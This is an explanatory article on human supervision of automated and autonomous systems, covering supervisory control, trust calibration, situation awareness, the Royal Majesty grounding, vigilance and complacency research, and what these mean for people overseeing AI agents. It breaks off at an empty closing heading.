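# Situation Awareness and Calibrated Trust in the Human Supervision of Autonomous Systems

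## What supervising an autonomous system involves

In human supervision of an autonomous system, a machine or program chooses and carries out actions without step-by-step instruction, while a person, the supervisor, watches it and steps in when necessary. Pilots supervise autopilots, control-room operators supervise power stations and chemical plants, and drivers supervise cars that steer themselves. Programmers and office workers have more recently begun to supervise AI agents, which are AI models that use tools (such as a web browser or a program that runs code) to carry out tasks with many steps.

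Automation is an older and broader term than autonomy, covering thermostats as well as drones that navigate themselves. No sharp line divides the two. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a study of how airmen and machines might share work, treats autonomy as very capable automation that can respond to situations its designers did not foresee. Most research on supervising such systems comes from human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, and much of it predates AI agents. Most of the vocabulary and much of the evidence therefore come from aircraft and control rooms.

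### Supervisory control

Engineers call the supervisor's job supervisory control, a term due mostly to Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) compare it to managing an office. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn these into detailed actions and report back in summary. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that because everything the supervisor knows about the process comes through the computer, the supervisor may not even know whether the computer is adjusting its actions to new readings from the world or just executing a list of commands.

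They divide the work into five functions. The supervisor *plans* what to hand over to the machine and when to shut it down, *instructs* the machine, *monitors* it as it runs and makes small adjustments, *intervenes* to stop a task or deal with an emergency, and *learns* from the experience in order to plan better. These functions repeat at different rates. The supervisor monitors and makes small corrections at very short intervals, returns less often to give new instructions after an intervention, and applies what was learned to the next plan only after a long delay. In *Automation*, Sheridan lists diagnosing as a separate function between monitoring and intervening. This distinction is useful because a supervisor can know that something is wrong well before knowing what it is.

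Some supervision is very simple. An elevator operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the "door open" button has monitored an automatic process and intervened in it. Other systems are so complex, and handle details so independently, that nobody could follow every event in them. Sheridan and Hennessy consider this the normal condition, and add that even a supervisor with access to all the information might be unable to weigh it.

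People who work with AI agents perform the same functions, though in different proportions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, found that they began overseeing the agent before typing a prompt, by choosing settings that limited what it could do. They then planned the task with the agent and reviewed its output afterwards, but did little monitoring while it ran. This may be sensible for code, since a developer can usually undo a bad change, but a later review cannot undo actions such as sending a message.

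### Stages and levels of automation

A machine can take over some parts of a job and leave others to a person. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguish four stages that can be automated: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. The level of automation is the machine's share of the work within each stage, which can range from none to all of it.

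The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System illustrates all four. It is designed to stop a pilot from flying into the ground, and the table compares what it does with a simpler design that an engineer might have chosen.

| Stage | A low level of automation | What the F-16 system does |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Instruments show height and speed, and the pilot reads them | Monitors continuously for an impending impact |
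| Analysing it | The pilot judges where the present course leads | Projects possible escape paths |
| Deciding | The system suggests a climb, and the pilot chooses | Starts a recovery at the last possible instant |
| Acting | The pilot moves the controls | Flies the recovery, then hands back the aircraft with its wings level |

The level of automation can differ from row to row. A designer could fully automate only the first two stages, producing a device that identifies a danger and sounds a warning but never operates the controls. An older scale, by Sheridan and William Verplank, had a single line of ten levels from all-human to all-machine, with no good place for such a mixture. The mixture matters to the supervisor because, according to the U.S. Air Force study, people keep track of a situation more easily when the machine helps to gather information or carry out actions than when it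 generates the options or picks among them.

Levels also apply to individual functions, not whole machines. The collision system fully controls one narrow job for a few seconds, while the pilot may do much of the remaining flying by hand. The Air Force study therefore classes the system as full autonomy. It uses "supervisory control" for cases where the machine carries out a whole function while a person sets its goals and can intervene. AI agents usually fall under supervisory control. An agent reads the files, works out what they mean for the task, and chooses and takes the next step, while a person sets the goal and stops the agent if necessary.

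### Approving each action, or watching and interrupting

Suppose one person supervises an AI agent that takes 500 actions a day, such as opening files, editing records, sending messages and running code. Five of these actions would do harm if they went through. One might send a customer's details to the wrong address, and another might delete records that somebody still needs. The supervisor does not know how many actions are harmful or which ones they are, and a harmful action may look much like a harmless one.

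The supervisor can deal with this agent in two ways. In the first, the agent stops before it acts and shows an approval request, a prompt to allow or refuse the action. In the second, the agent runs freely while the supervisor follows its progress and interrupts when something looks wrong. If the supervisor does nothing, the agent waits in the first case and carries on in the second. A lapse of attention should therefore delay the work in the first case and may lead to harm in the second. Approval requests keep this advantage only as long as the supervisor reads them, because an agent whose every request is allowed without being read is in effect running freely.

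A person can take several roles between doing the work and only watching it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name five roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They argue that the choice of role is a design decision separate from the agent's capability, since a developer can make even a very capable agent ask before every step. The approver sees only the consequential actions and the problems that the agent cannot solve alone. The agent must therefore recognize which actions are consequential, which Feng and colleagues list as an open question. The observer can only read the agent's logs and press an emergency off-switch.

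Many people who use agents take a role between approver and observer. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks for approval of each action by default, but users can turn these requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from start to stop). Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of method in which experienced users stop approving actions in advance and instead step in when something needs redirection.

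That is plausible, but the figures count interruptions, not harmful actions caught. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who no longer approve actions in advance also have more opportunities to interrupt, however closely they are watching.

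Approving an agent's requests properly is demanding work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says that it requires the supervisor to judge each request as an expert in the task would, guard against unintended effects, and keep in mind the agent's goals, multi-step plan, progress and past actions. Suppose, for example, that an agent asks to delete a folder. This may be harmless or disastrous, depending on whether the agent copied the contents an hour earlier. A supervisor who has lost track of the agent's actions cannot tell which from the request alone.

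### Awareness, trust and reliance

The supervisor in that example lacks situation awareness, which means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. The supervisor also needs a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves and why, because it is hard to anticipate anything without one.

No supervisor can check everything, so trust partly takes the place of checking. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation marked by uncertainty and vulnerability. The review distinguishes trust from reliance, which is the behaviour of letting the system's action or advice stand. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a machine but leave it off because starting it takes too much effort. A supervisor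 who doubts an agent may still approve its requests because forty more are waiting.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, rather than exceeding the system's abilities (over-trust) or falling short of them (under-trust). It has to match the system's ability at the specific task as well as its average ability, because an agent that is excellent at sorting files may be poor at judging who should receive them.

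The usual terms for the behaviour that follows from bad calibration come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse is failing to rely on it when one should. They also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a job without due regard for the people who must work with the result. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after its automatic navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship was off course for at least a day before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

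What supervisors notice affects how much they trust the system. Their trust affects how much they rely on the system and how closely they monitor it, which in turn determines what they notice next. For example, a supervisor might read every action an agent takes on the first morning and find nothing wrong. The supervisor reasonably trusts the agent more, skims its actions that afternoon, and misses a harmful one. Because nobody saw the harmful action, it doesn't lower the supervisor's trust, and the supervisor skims even more lightly the next day.

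Too little trust can also reinforce itself. If the supervisor sees a harmful action before any successes, they may check everything or take the work back altogether. Sheridan and Hennessy describe operators who do both when they lack trust in a system, even one that deserves it. A supervisor who has stopped using the agent will see none of its later successes. Whether trust is too high or too low, the error keeps the supervisor from seeing the evidence that would correct it, so they cannot count on experience alone to calibrate their trust.

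### The automation conundrum

Supervising a system gets harder as the system performs better. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), a review by former Air Force chief scientist Mica Endsley, calls this the automation conundrum. As a system becomes more autonomous, reliable and robust, its supervisor tends to lose situation awareness and become less likely to be able to take over when necessary. People attend less to a machine that seldom fails, and watching a task engages them less than doing it.

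In early tests of self-driving cars, test drivers had to take over less often as the years passed, but they had to be just as ready to do so. Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, cites California reports on disengagements, in which the automatic driving stops and the human driver takes over. The cars of Google, later Waymo, went 1,244 miles per disengagement in 2015 and 5,596 in 2017, more than four times as far. Endsley compares these figures with American human drivers' rate of about 490,000 miles per crash. The two measures are not equivalent, since a disengagement does not necessarily mean that a crash was coming, and self-driving cars have improved a great deal since 2017.

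In the early 1980s, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned that automation creates new difficulties for the people left in charge of it. Endsley's later article *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) argues that those warnings still apply, and that AI adds to the difficulties because it takes over thinking tasks and is hard to understand.

The conundrum concerns the supervisor's readiness, and it does not imply that better systems are more dangerous. A system that fails a tenth as often may do less total harm even if its supervisor catches a smaller share of the failures. This depends on how far that share falls and how bad the remaining failures are, and Endsley does not quantify either in stating the conundrum.

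## How a supervisor knows what is going on

Endsley published the standard theory of situation awareness in 1995. The theory treats awareness as a state of knowledge, separate from the looking and thinking that produce it. This knowledge has three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. People have to keep updating it because the situation changes while they think.

### Three levels of awareness

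Suppose an AI agent is drafting a message to a customer. Reading the address on the draft is perception, realising that it belongs to a different customer with a similar name is comprehension, and foreseeing that the agent is about to attach the first customer's account file is projection. A supervisor who foresees this can stop the agent in time. The levels build on one another, but people don't go through them in strict order. They use what they already understand to decide where to look next, and they often fill in facts they haven't checked.

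Goals determine which facts are relevant. A supervisor who wants to clear a backlog checks whether the draft is finished, while one who worries about privacy checks where it is going. A striking event can also make people drop one goal for another. A supervisor clearing a backlog might start to think about privacy if the address looks odd, but probably won't if it looks plausible.

Working memory, which holds the few things a person has in mind at any moment, tightly limits all this. At 500 actions in an eight-hour day, the agent acts about once a minute. If it copies a folder at ten o'clock, it will have taken about sixty more actions by eleven, and nobody can hold sixty separate actions in mind while judging the next one.

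Mental models let supervisors work around the limit. A supervisor who recognises that the agent is preparing the month-end invoices can treat thirty actions as one familiar job and know roughly what should come next. But people also interpret events as their model suggests and assume that details they have not seen are normal, so a supervisor with the wrong model may not realise that anything is missing.

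### Where attention goes

Nobody can perceive something without attending to it, and a supervisor usually has more sources of information than they can watch at once. The SEEV model, developed by the psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues, predicts how people divide their attention among them. Its name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value, which a common version of the model combines in a weighted sum:

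attention to a source = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

Salience (S) is how strongly the source catches the eye, so a flashing light scores higher than a steady one. Effort (EF) is the work needed to get to it, such as turning one's head or opening another window. Expectancy (EX) is how likely the source is to show something new, and value (V) is how much that information matters. The lowercase letters are weights. An ideal observer would decide where to look by expectancy and value alone, but salience and effort also influence real people.

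Wickens, Sebok and Bzostek tested the model against records of where pilots looked in a realistic simulator of an automated Boeing 747 cockpit. The predicted and actual distributions of attention correlated at 0.85. An extended version also predicts whether people notice a change. In a simpler simulator, it predicted differences in how quickly and accurately pilots noticed changes to the autopilot's mode indicators, with correlations above 0.95 across conditions. These figures show that the model predicts averages well, which is easier than predicting whether a particular pilot will notice a particular change.

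The table applies the model to the supervisor of the AI agent. The scores, from 0 to 3, are invented, and all the weights are 1.

| Source | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's running summary, in the main window | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| A list of approval requests, with a coloured counter | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| A log of who received each message, two menus away | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

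The log is the first thing the supervisor will stop checking, even though it has the highest value. Its score will probably fall further with time. Harmful actions are rare, and not all of them are misdirected messages, so the supervisor will find nothing on nearly every check and expectancy will drop towards zero. A designer can't raise expectancy by making faults more frequent, but moving the log into the main window would remove the effort of checking it.

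A supervisor can look at a source of information without noticing what it shows. In realistic cockpit simulations, how often pilots missed an event depended heavily on whether they expected it and where it appeared.

### Awareness of the machine

A supervisor has to keep track of the machine as well as the world it acts on. A driver may see the road clearly and still be wrong about whether the car is steering itself.

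Many such errors concern the machine's mode, the state that determines what it does with a given input. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) compares cockpit modes to those of a universal remote control. If the remote is in TV mode, pressing the power button to start the DVD player turns off the television instead. The consequences can be far worse in an aircraft. In January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 crashed into a mountainside on its approach to Strasbourg. According to the French investigation, as recounted in the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the pilots had meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but had set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, and the two displays looked almost identical.

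Those pilots had entered the number themselves, but Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied a subtler problem, in which the machine changes mode without a new instruction. They examined the flight management system, the computer that can fly an airliner along a programmed route. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) combined a study of pilots' experiences with the system in service and an experiment on how well pilots understood and tracked it. "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?", one of the papers in the report, is named after a pilot's question.

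A person using a simple device can work out its current mode by remembering every button they have pressed. A flight management system can also change mode on its own, for example when the aircraft reaches a set altitude, so a pilot may remember every input correctly and still be wrong about the mode. Sarter and Woods argue that greater autonomy therefore creates new kinds of mode error, and that designers make the problem worse when they add modes without helping pilots track them.

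From the 1980s onwards, pilots asked much the same questions about such surprises: what is it doing now, why did it do that, and what will it do next? These questions correspond to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, applied to the machine.

AI agents have modes too. An agent may be working on a test copy of a database or on the live one, and its approval requests may be on or off. A supervisor who mistakenly believes that the agent is using the test copy can watch it delete a thousand customer records and feel no alarm. The supervisor has perceived the deletions correctly but misjudged their consequences.

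### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995. At 22:25 the next evening it ran onto a shoal ten miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The weather was clear, and the NTSB found only one fault in the navigation equipment, a cable that had come loose.

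About 52 minutes after departure, the cable connection between the ship's GPS receiver and its antenna failed. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and compass heading without allowing for wind or current. The autopilot was steering by the receiver's positions. The receiver now marked them as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to check for that mark. It kept steering as if the positions came from satellites, while an east-northeasterly wind pushed the ship steadily off its track.

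The crew's first failure was not perceiving that the receiver had changed mode. The receiver signalled the change with one second of chirps. It then displayed "DR" and "SOL", for dead reckoning and the loss of a satellite solution, in characters much smaller than the rest of its status information. The receiver stood in the chart room, behind the console where the watch officer could spend most of a shift. In SEEV's terms, the warning had low salience and took effort to reach, and three and a half years of reliable service had given the officers little reason to expect it.

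Even so, the officers went to the receiver every hour to copy its coordinates onto a chart. All of them testified that they had not seen the letters, although they knew what the letters meant. The NTSB suggests that the officers may have learned to ignore the letters because they had often appeared during brief interruptions of the signal.

Comprehension failed as well. The officers' hourly plots could not serve as a check on the autopilot, because the plotted positions came from the same receiver as those on the electronic map. The officers also relied on an alarm that sounded if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres from one that the autopilot calculated by its own dead reckoning. The alarm stayed silent because the receiver was now using dead reckoning too, with the same speed and compass data. The NTSB thinks the officers probably did not know about this limitation.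 Watching the console more closely would not have filled this gap in their mental model.

The ship also had a Loran-C receiver, which used radio stations on land and could have exposed the error. The chief officer testified that he compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the ship's position, which must by then have been well over ten miles off its track. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two receivers.

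The chief officer's projection was sound, but it started from the wrong position. At about 16:45 he told the master that the buoy marking the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes was two and a half hours away. A target appeared on the radar at the expected time, bearing and distance, and the ship passed it at about 19:20. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, and he took it to be the right buoy. It was probably a different one, marking a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. His comprehension of the ship's situation was wrong, but his prediction appeared to have come true, which must have made the false picture more convincing.

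The second officer took over at 20:00. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The red lights were on Nantucket and should not have been visible from the shipping lanes. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He had the facts, so the failure was again one of comprehension. He also failed to see the next buoy but told the master he had seen it, later explaining that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The master had asked about the buoys to confirm the ship's progress, and because he believed his officer, his own awareness was now wrong.

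Because of two settings, the crew missed further chances to perceive the danger. The radar in use was set to a range of six miles, but the twelve-mile setting would have shown Nantucket. The depth alarm was still set to zero metres, as it would be in harbour. At the usual three metres, it might have warned the crew as much as 40 minutes before the ship ran aground.

The NTSB found that the probable causes included the officers' overreliance on the automated equipment and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. They also included the cruise line's poor training and deficiencies in the equipment's design and operating procedures.

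### Measuring awareness

Researchers using a simulator can ask a crew what it knows, whereas investigators have to reconstruct this afterwards. In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze the simulation without warning, blank the displays and ask about all three levels of situation awareness. They then compare the answers with the simulator's record. They might ask a person supervising an AI agent which folder the agent is working in, whether it can still undo its last change, and what it will do next.

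The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the displays on and the work running. The person signals that they are ready for a question, and researchers then ask it and time the answer. A quick answer counts as good awareness even if the person had to look it up, on the reasoning that someone who knows exactly where to find a fact does not need to memorise it. The delay before the person accepts the question roughly measures workload.

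Freezing the work for SAGAT interrupts it and may test memory more than understanding, while SPAM's questions during the work add to the person's load and may point them towards something they had missed. Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis of studies using the two methods found SAGAT more sensitive and found little support for the worries about memory and interruption. SPAM's questions did sometimes interfere with the work. According to the annotated reading list in UC San Diego's *Situational Awareness*, Endsley also argued in the analysis for using SAGAT with teams.

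Endsley invented SAGAT, one of the two methods, so independent evidence is useful. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) examined 14 systematic reviews covering more than 477 studies and 38 measuring tools. It found the most extensive evidence of validity for SAGAT, but also concerns about its usability. Evidence for most of the other tools was limited. This is somewhat reassuring, although the 14 reviews may include Endsley's own.

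Self-rating is easier to carry out. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate their understanding of the situation (U), the demands it made on their attention (D) and the attention they had available (S). The score is U − (D − S). But people can't report what they don't know they have missed. The *Royal Majesty*'s second officer would probably have rated his understanding highly at 22:00, when the map and the chart agreed and the alarm was silent. A low rating of demand can mislead in the same way. In simulated air combat, some pilots with a poor grasp of the tactical situation had a low workload and performed badly because they did not realise they should have been working harder. Self-ratings are still useful as a measure of confidence, and high confidence combined with a low SAGAT score is a warning sign.

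An organisation that uses AI agents could use the freeze method by pausing an agent at random moments and questioning its supervisor. It could check most of the supervisor's answers against the agent's records. This would give results much sooner than waiting to see how many of the five harmful actions the supervisor misses, particularly since a missed action may go unnoticed for weeks.

### Does the concept explain anything?

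Some researchers doubt that situation awareness explains anything. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, object that concepts of this kind give a familiar experience a technical name without breaking it down into measurable parts. An explanation that only relabels the event cannot be proved false. Dekker's *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015) illustrates the problem with a circular argument first described by John Flach, in which the operator lost situation awareness because of complacency, and the evidence of complacency is that the operator lost situation awareness. Dekker adds that "loss of situation awareness" is a judgement made in hindsight, meaning only that investigators now know more than the people involved did at the time.

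This criticism applies to the account of the *Royal Majesty* above. The red lights count as evidence of failed comprehension only because the reader knows the lights were on Nantucket. It is circular to say that the ship grounded because its officers lost situation awareness and then to cite the grounding as proof that they lost it.

In their 2008 reply to the critics, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens cite a large body of experiments on situation awareness, workload and trust. They argue that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiological signals and self-reports, and can support the measures with computer models. They also argue that the concepts are distinct from performance. This distinction matters because the circular argument depends on inferring poor awareness from a poor result. SAGAT questions are asked before anyone knows the result, so a person can score high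 and then perform badly, or score low and perform well.

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. The association should be nearly perfect if awareness were only another name for performance, and absent if the concept were empty. A moderate association fits the view of the concept's defenders better than that of its critics. It doesn't prove that awareness causes good performance, since skilled people may both be more aware and perform better.

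The reply is much weaker as a defence of accident reports. No one questioned the second officer of the *Royal Majesty* at 21:00, so his awareness at that time must be inferred from what he did and later said. Here the critics seem to be right that the phrase adds little to a list of the signals he received and how he responded.

A third group wants to keep the concept but apply it to more than individuals. Neville Stanton and colleagues treat awareness as a property of a whole system of people and equipment, whose members each hold different information and pass on what others need. *Broken components versus broken systems* (Salmon, Walker and Stanton, 2015) argues, in reply to Dekker, that systems rather than individuals lose situation awareness, and that his criticism assumes awareness belongs only to individuals. Woods's opening paper in the 1993 report by Sarter and Woods had already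 proposed studying people, computers, alarms and even paper notes as a single cognitive system.

This view suits the *Royal Majesty* well. All the evidence of the error was on the ship: the receiver displayed its change of mode, Loran-C had the correct position, and the lookouts had seen the red lights. The crew and equipment failed to pass information from one place to another, including from the second officer to the master, and we would miss most of that if we analyzed only one officer's mind.

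But a display can show a fact that no one understands, and only a person who understood the danger could have decided to turn the ship. The system view helps find where information wasn't passed on, but it can't replace asking what the supervisor knew, because the supervisor is the one who has to intervene.

Endsley's levels are therefore still useful for sorting failures, provided that something other than the accident shows what the person knew. Sorting them matters in practice because different failures need different remedies. Larger letters on the GPS receiver would have helped with perception, but the officers would still have needed to be taught why the position alarm could stay silent. Neither remedy would have made the second officer tell the master the truth about the buoy.

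## Why attention fades when the system works well

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* missed the warning on a GPS receiver that had worked well for years. People may miss a reliable system's failures because they have been watching too long, because they see failures too rarely to expect one, or because other work takes up their attention. Experiments can separate these causes, which don't all have the same remedy.

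### Time on watch

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why radar operators missed signals as a watch went on. In his "clock test", published in 1948, a pointer moved around a blank dial in small regular steps and occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. The watcher had to press a key at each double jump. The jumps were easy to see, but detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour, and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement, and have since found it in people who look for network intrusions, operate semi-automated trains or control industrial processes.

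Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued in 2008 that people find long watches demanding and finish them more stressed, and that blood flow in the brain slows as detections fall. On this view, watchers tire because they have no chance to recover during the task, not because it is too easy, so a supervisor can be worn out by a day on which nothing happened. Boredom seems the more obvious cause, and a telephone call in the middle of Mackworth's test did improve performance.

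Detections can also fall because people change how they decide. Signal detection theory separates a watcher's sensitivity (how well they can tell a signal from a non-signal) from their criterion (how much evidence they want before reporting a signal). A watcher who adopts a stricter criterion misses more signals but raises fewer false alarms. In many vigilance experiments, false alarms fall along with detections, so part of the decrement comes from watchers who have learned how rare signals are and no longer report doubtful ones.

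Sensitivity is more likely to fall when events come quickly and the watcher has to compare each one with a standard held in memory. An AI agent that acts once a minute is slow compared with laboratory tasks, but its supervisor relies heavily on memory, so the laboratory results don't settle which kind of decline to expect.

### Rare faults

People are more likely to miss things that are rare, even when they haven't been watching for long. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for a tool among overlapping pictures of everyday objects, a rough imitation of screening luggage by X-ray. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, people also gave up sooner, often in less time than it usually took to find one.

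Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff suspected that people missed rare targets because they were pressing the "nothing there" key out of habit. When they let people correct their last answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. Wolfe's group then tried more complicated, luggage-like pictures, and people still missed many targets even when they could correct their answers. In a 2013 study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers that the researchers had added to their ordinary screening work, but only 12% when they read the same cases in a session where half the patients had cancer.

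Five harmful actions in 500 is 1%, the lowest rate in the luggage experiment. If the agent's supervisor read all 500 actions but also missed 30% of the harmful ones, one or two would get through each day. The comparison is loose, because a tool has a recognisable shape, while a misaddressed message may look like any other.

The luggage figures also help answer whether a better system can do more harm because its supervisor catches a smaller share of its faults, a question the automation conundrum leaves open. Suppose a system's faults fall from 100 in every 1,000 actions to 10. At the miss rates Wolfe and his co-authors found, the supervisor would miss a larger share of the faults, but only 3 would get through instead of 16. The higher miss rate is therefore no reason to prefer a less reliable system, unless the remaining faults are much more serious.

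### Complacency

Most supervisors have something else to do while they watch. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes an experiment in which 40 people used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

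For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with a constant routine detected about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% for those whose routine kept switching. Parasuraman and his colleagues called this complacency, which generally means monitoring a system less than its failures warrant.

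The change in the automation's reliability seems to have kept people watching. The changing routine caught about 72% of malfunctions on average, between the rates of the two constant routines. If people adjusted their monitoring to average reliability, the changing group's own detection rate should also have been between those of the other two groups, but it was higher than both.

When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automated routine was. Complacency in this sense therefore comes from how people divide their attention between tasks. The vigilance decrement, however, can affect someone with nothing else to do, so an agent's supervisor could still miss harmful actions late in the day even if relieved of all other work.

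Indramani Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman later tested whether people missed failures because the automated task was at the edge of the screen. They moved the task to the centre for a new group of twelve people, but those with a constant routine still monitored it poorly. Moving the agent's recipient log into the main window would make it easier to check, as the SEEV model suggests, but on this evidence the supervisor might still not take it in.

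All these routines were far less reliable than the AI agent, which acts harmlessly 99% of the time. People may watch such an agent even less, but the flight experiments did not test a system nearly that reliable.

### Out of the loop

A supervisor who notices a failure must still work out what has happened and what to do. People who have only been watching are slow at both, a difficulty known as the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley attributes it to poor monitoring, changes in the feedback people receive, and a shift from active to passive processing of information. Over time, people may also lose the skill to do the work themselves.

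Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this problem in 1995 with a navigation task. Different groups got different amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a recommendation. The help ranged from none to having the system make every decision. The researchers then withdrew the system, and everyone had to decide alone. People who had relied on it took longer to decide than those who had worked without it, and the delay was associated with poorer situation awareness. After full automation, people still perceived the basic facts but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had processed information passively, since those who had kept a part in the decisions lost less awareness.

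This fits an older finding from memory research that people remember words they produced themselves better than words they only read. A supervisor who chose the folder for an agent's files will probably remember it better than one who only saw its name in a log.

People supervising an automated system can watch the right place and still fail to act. *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation* (Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) reviews a test in which drivers followed another vehicle in a highly automated car. When a conflict arose on the road, 28% of the drivers crashed, mainly because they trusted the car so much. The original study, by Trent Victor and colleagues, found that drivers could crash with their eyes on the obstacle and their hands on the wheel. They had seen the danger but expected the car to deal with it.

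### Does more automation make failures worse?

If passive watching causes the trouble, a machine's failures should be harder to handle when it does more of the job. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey examined this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it took over later stages of the work, such as deciding and acting, or did more within a stage.

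Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each study and correlated the ranks. A correlation of 1 would mean that the measure always rose as automation increased, and a correlation of −1 would mean that it always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
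| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was thus associated with better routine performance and worse recovery from failure. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The pattern was stronger in the six experiments that compared a machine that only gathered or analysed information with one that also chose the action. In those experiments, the degree of automation had an average correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure.

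The evidence is weaker than the correlation of −0.90 suggests, because only two of the six experiments measured a return to manual work, and Onnasch and Manzey were among the researchers on both. The boundary between informing and deciding makes psychological sense and fits Endsley and Kiris's result, but there is little evidence for the size of the jump.

The awareness result also calls for caution, because five experiments found that awareness fell with more automation, but four found no effect and two found a rise. Onnasch and colleagues also counted some errors, such as following the machine's bad advice, as signs of poor awareness, which comes close to the circular argument that Flach and Dekker objected to.

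Most of the experiments used students, and only three used experts in realistic simulations. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope power plant simulator. The crews followed realistic procedures with different amounts of automation. Their situation awareness rose as automation increased, and the expected effects on workload and performance after a failure did not appear.

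The dispute that followed was partly about what had failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues point out in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the computer system helped crews test the plant's pressure relief system. In the failure scenario, a valve did not close, but the computer system kept working. Unsurprisingly, it did not hurt the crews' handling of the broken valve, and it may well have helped them.

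Wickens and colleagues raise four further objections. The awareness test asked which plant readings were important, and an operator could answer that without knowing their current values. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare it with performance during failures. It may have had too few crews to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings of how far out of the loop they were did follow the predicted pattern.

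In their response, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning still conclude that the effect lacks support in complex work. Elsewhere, they argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from simple tasks cannot predict performance in a control room. However, in *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues studied experts using three realistic levels of automation in a complex simulation and confirmed some of the laboratory findings.

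The objection about what failed seems the strongest, particularly for AI agents. When an agent sends a customer's details to the wrong address, the automation itself has failed, as it did in the laboratory experiments. The nuclear study is a better guide to cases where the agent works properly and helps a person deal with a fault elsewhere. It does show that experts can use more automation without losing awareness, at least as that study measured it. The size of the lumberjack effect among experienced professionals remains unknown.

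### Programmers checking an AI agent's code

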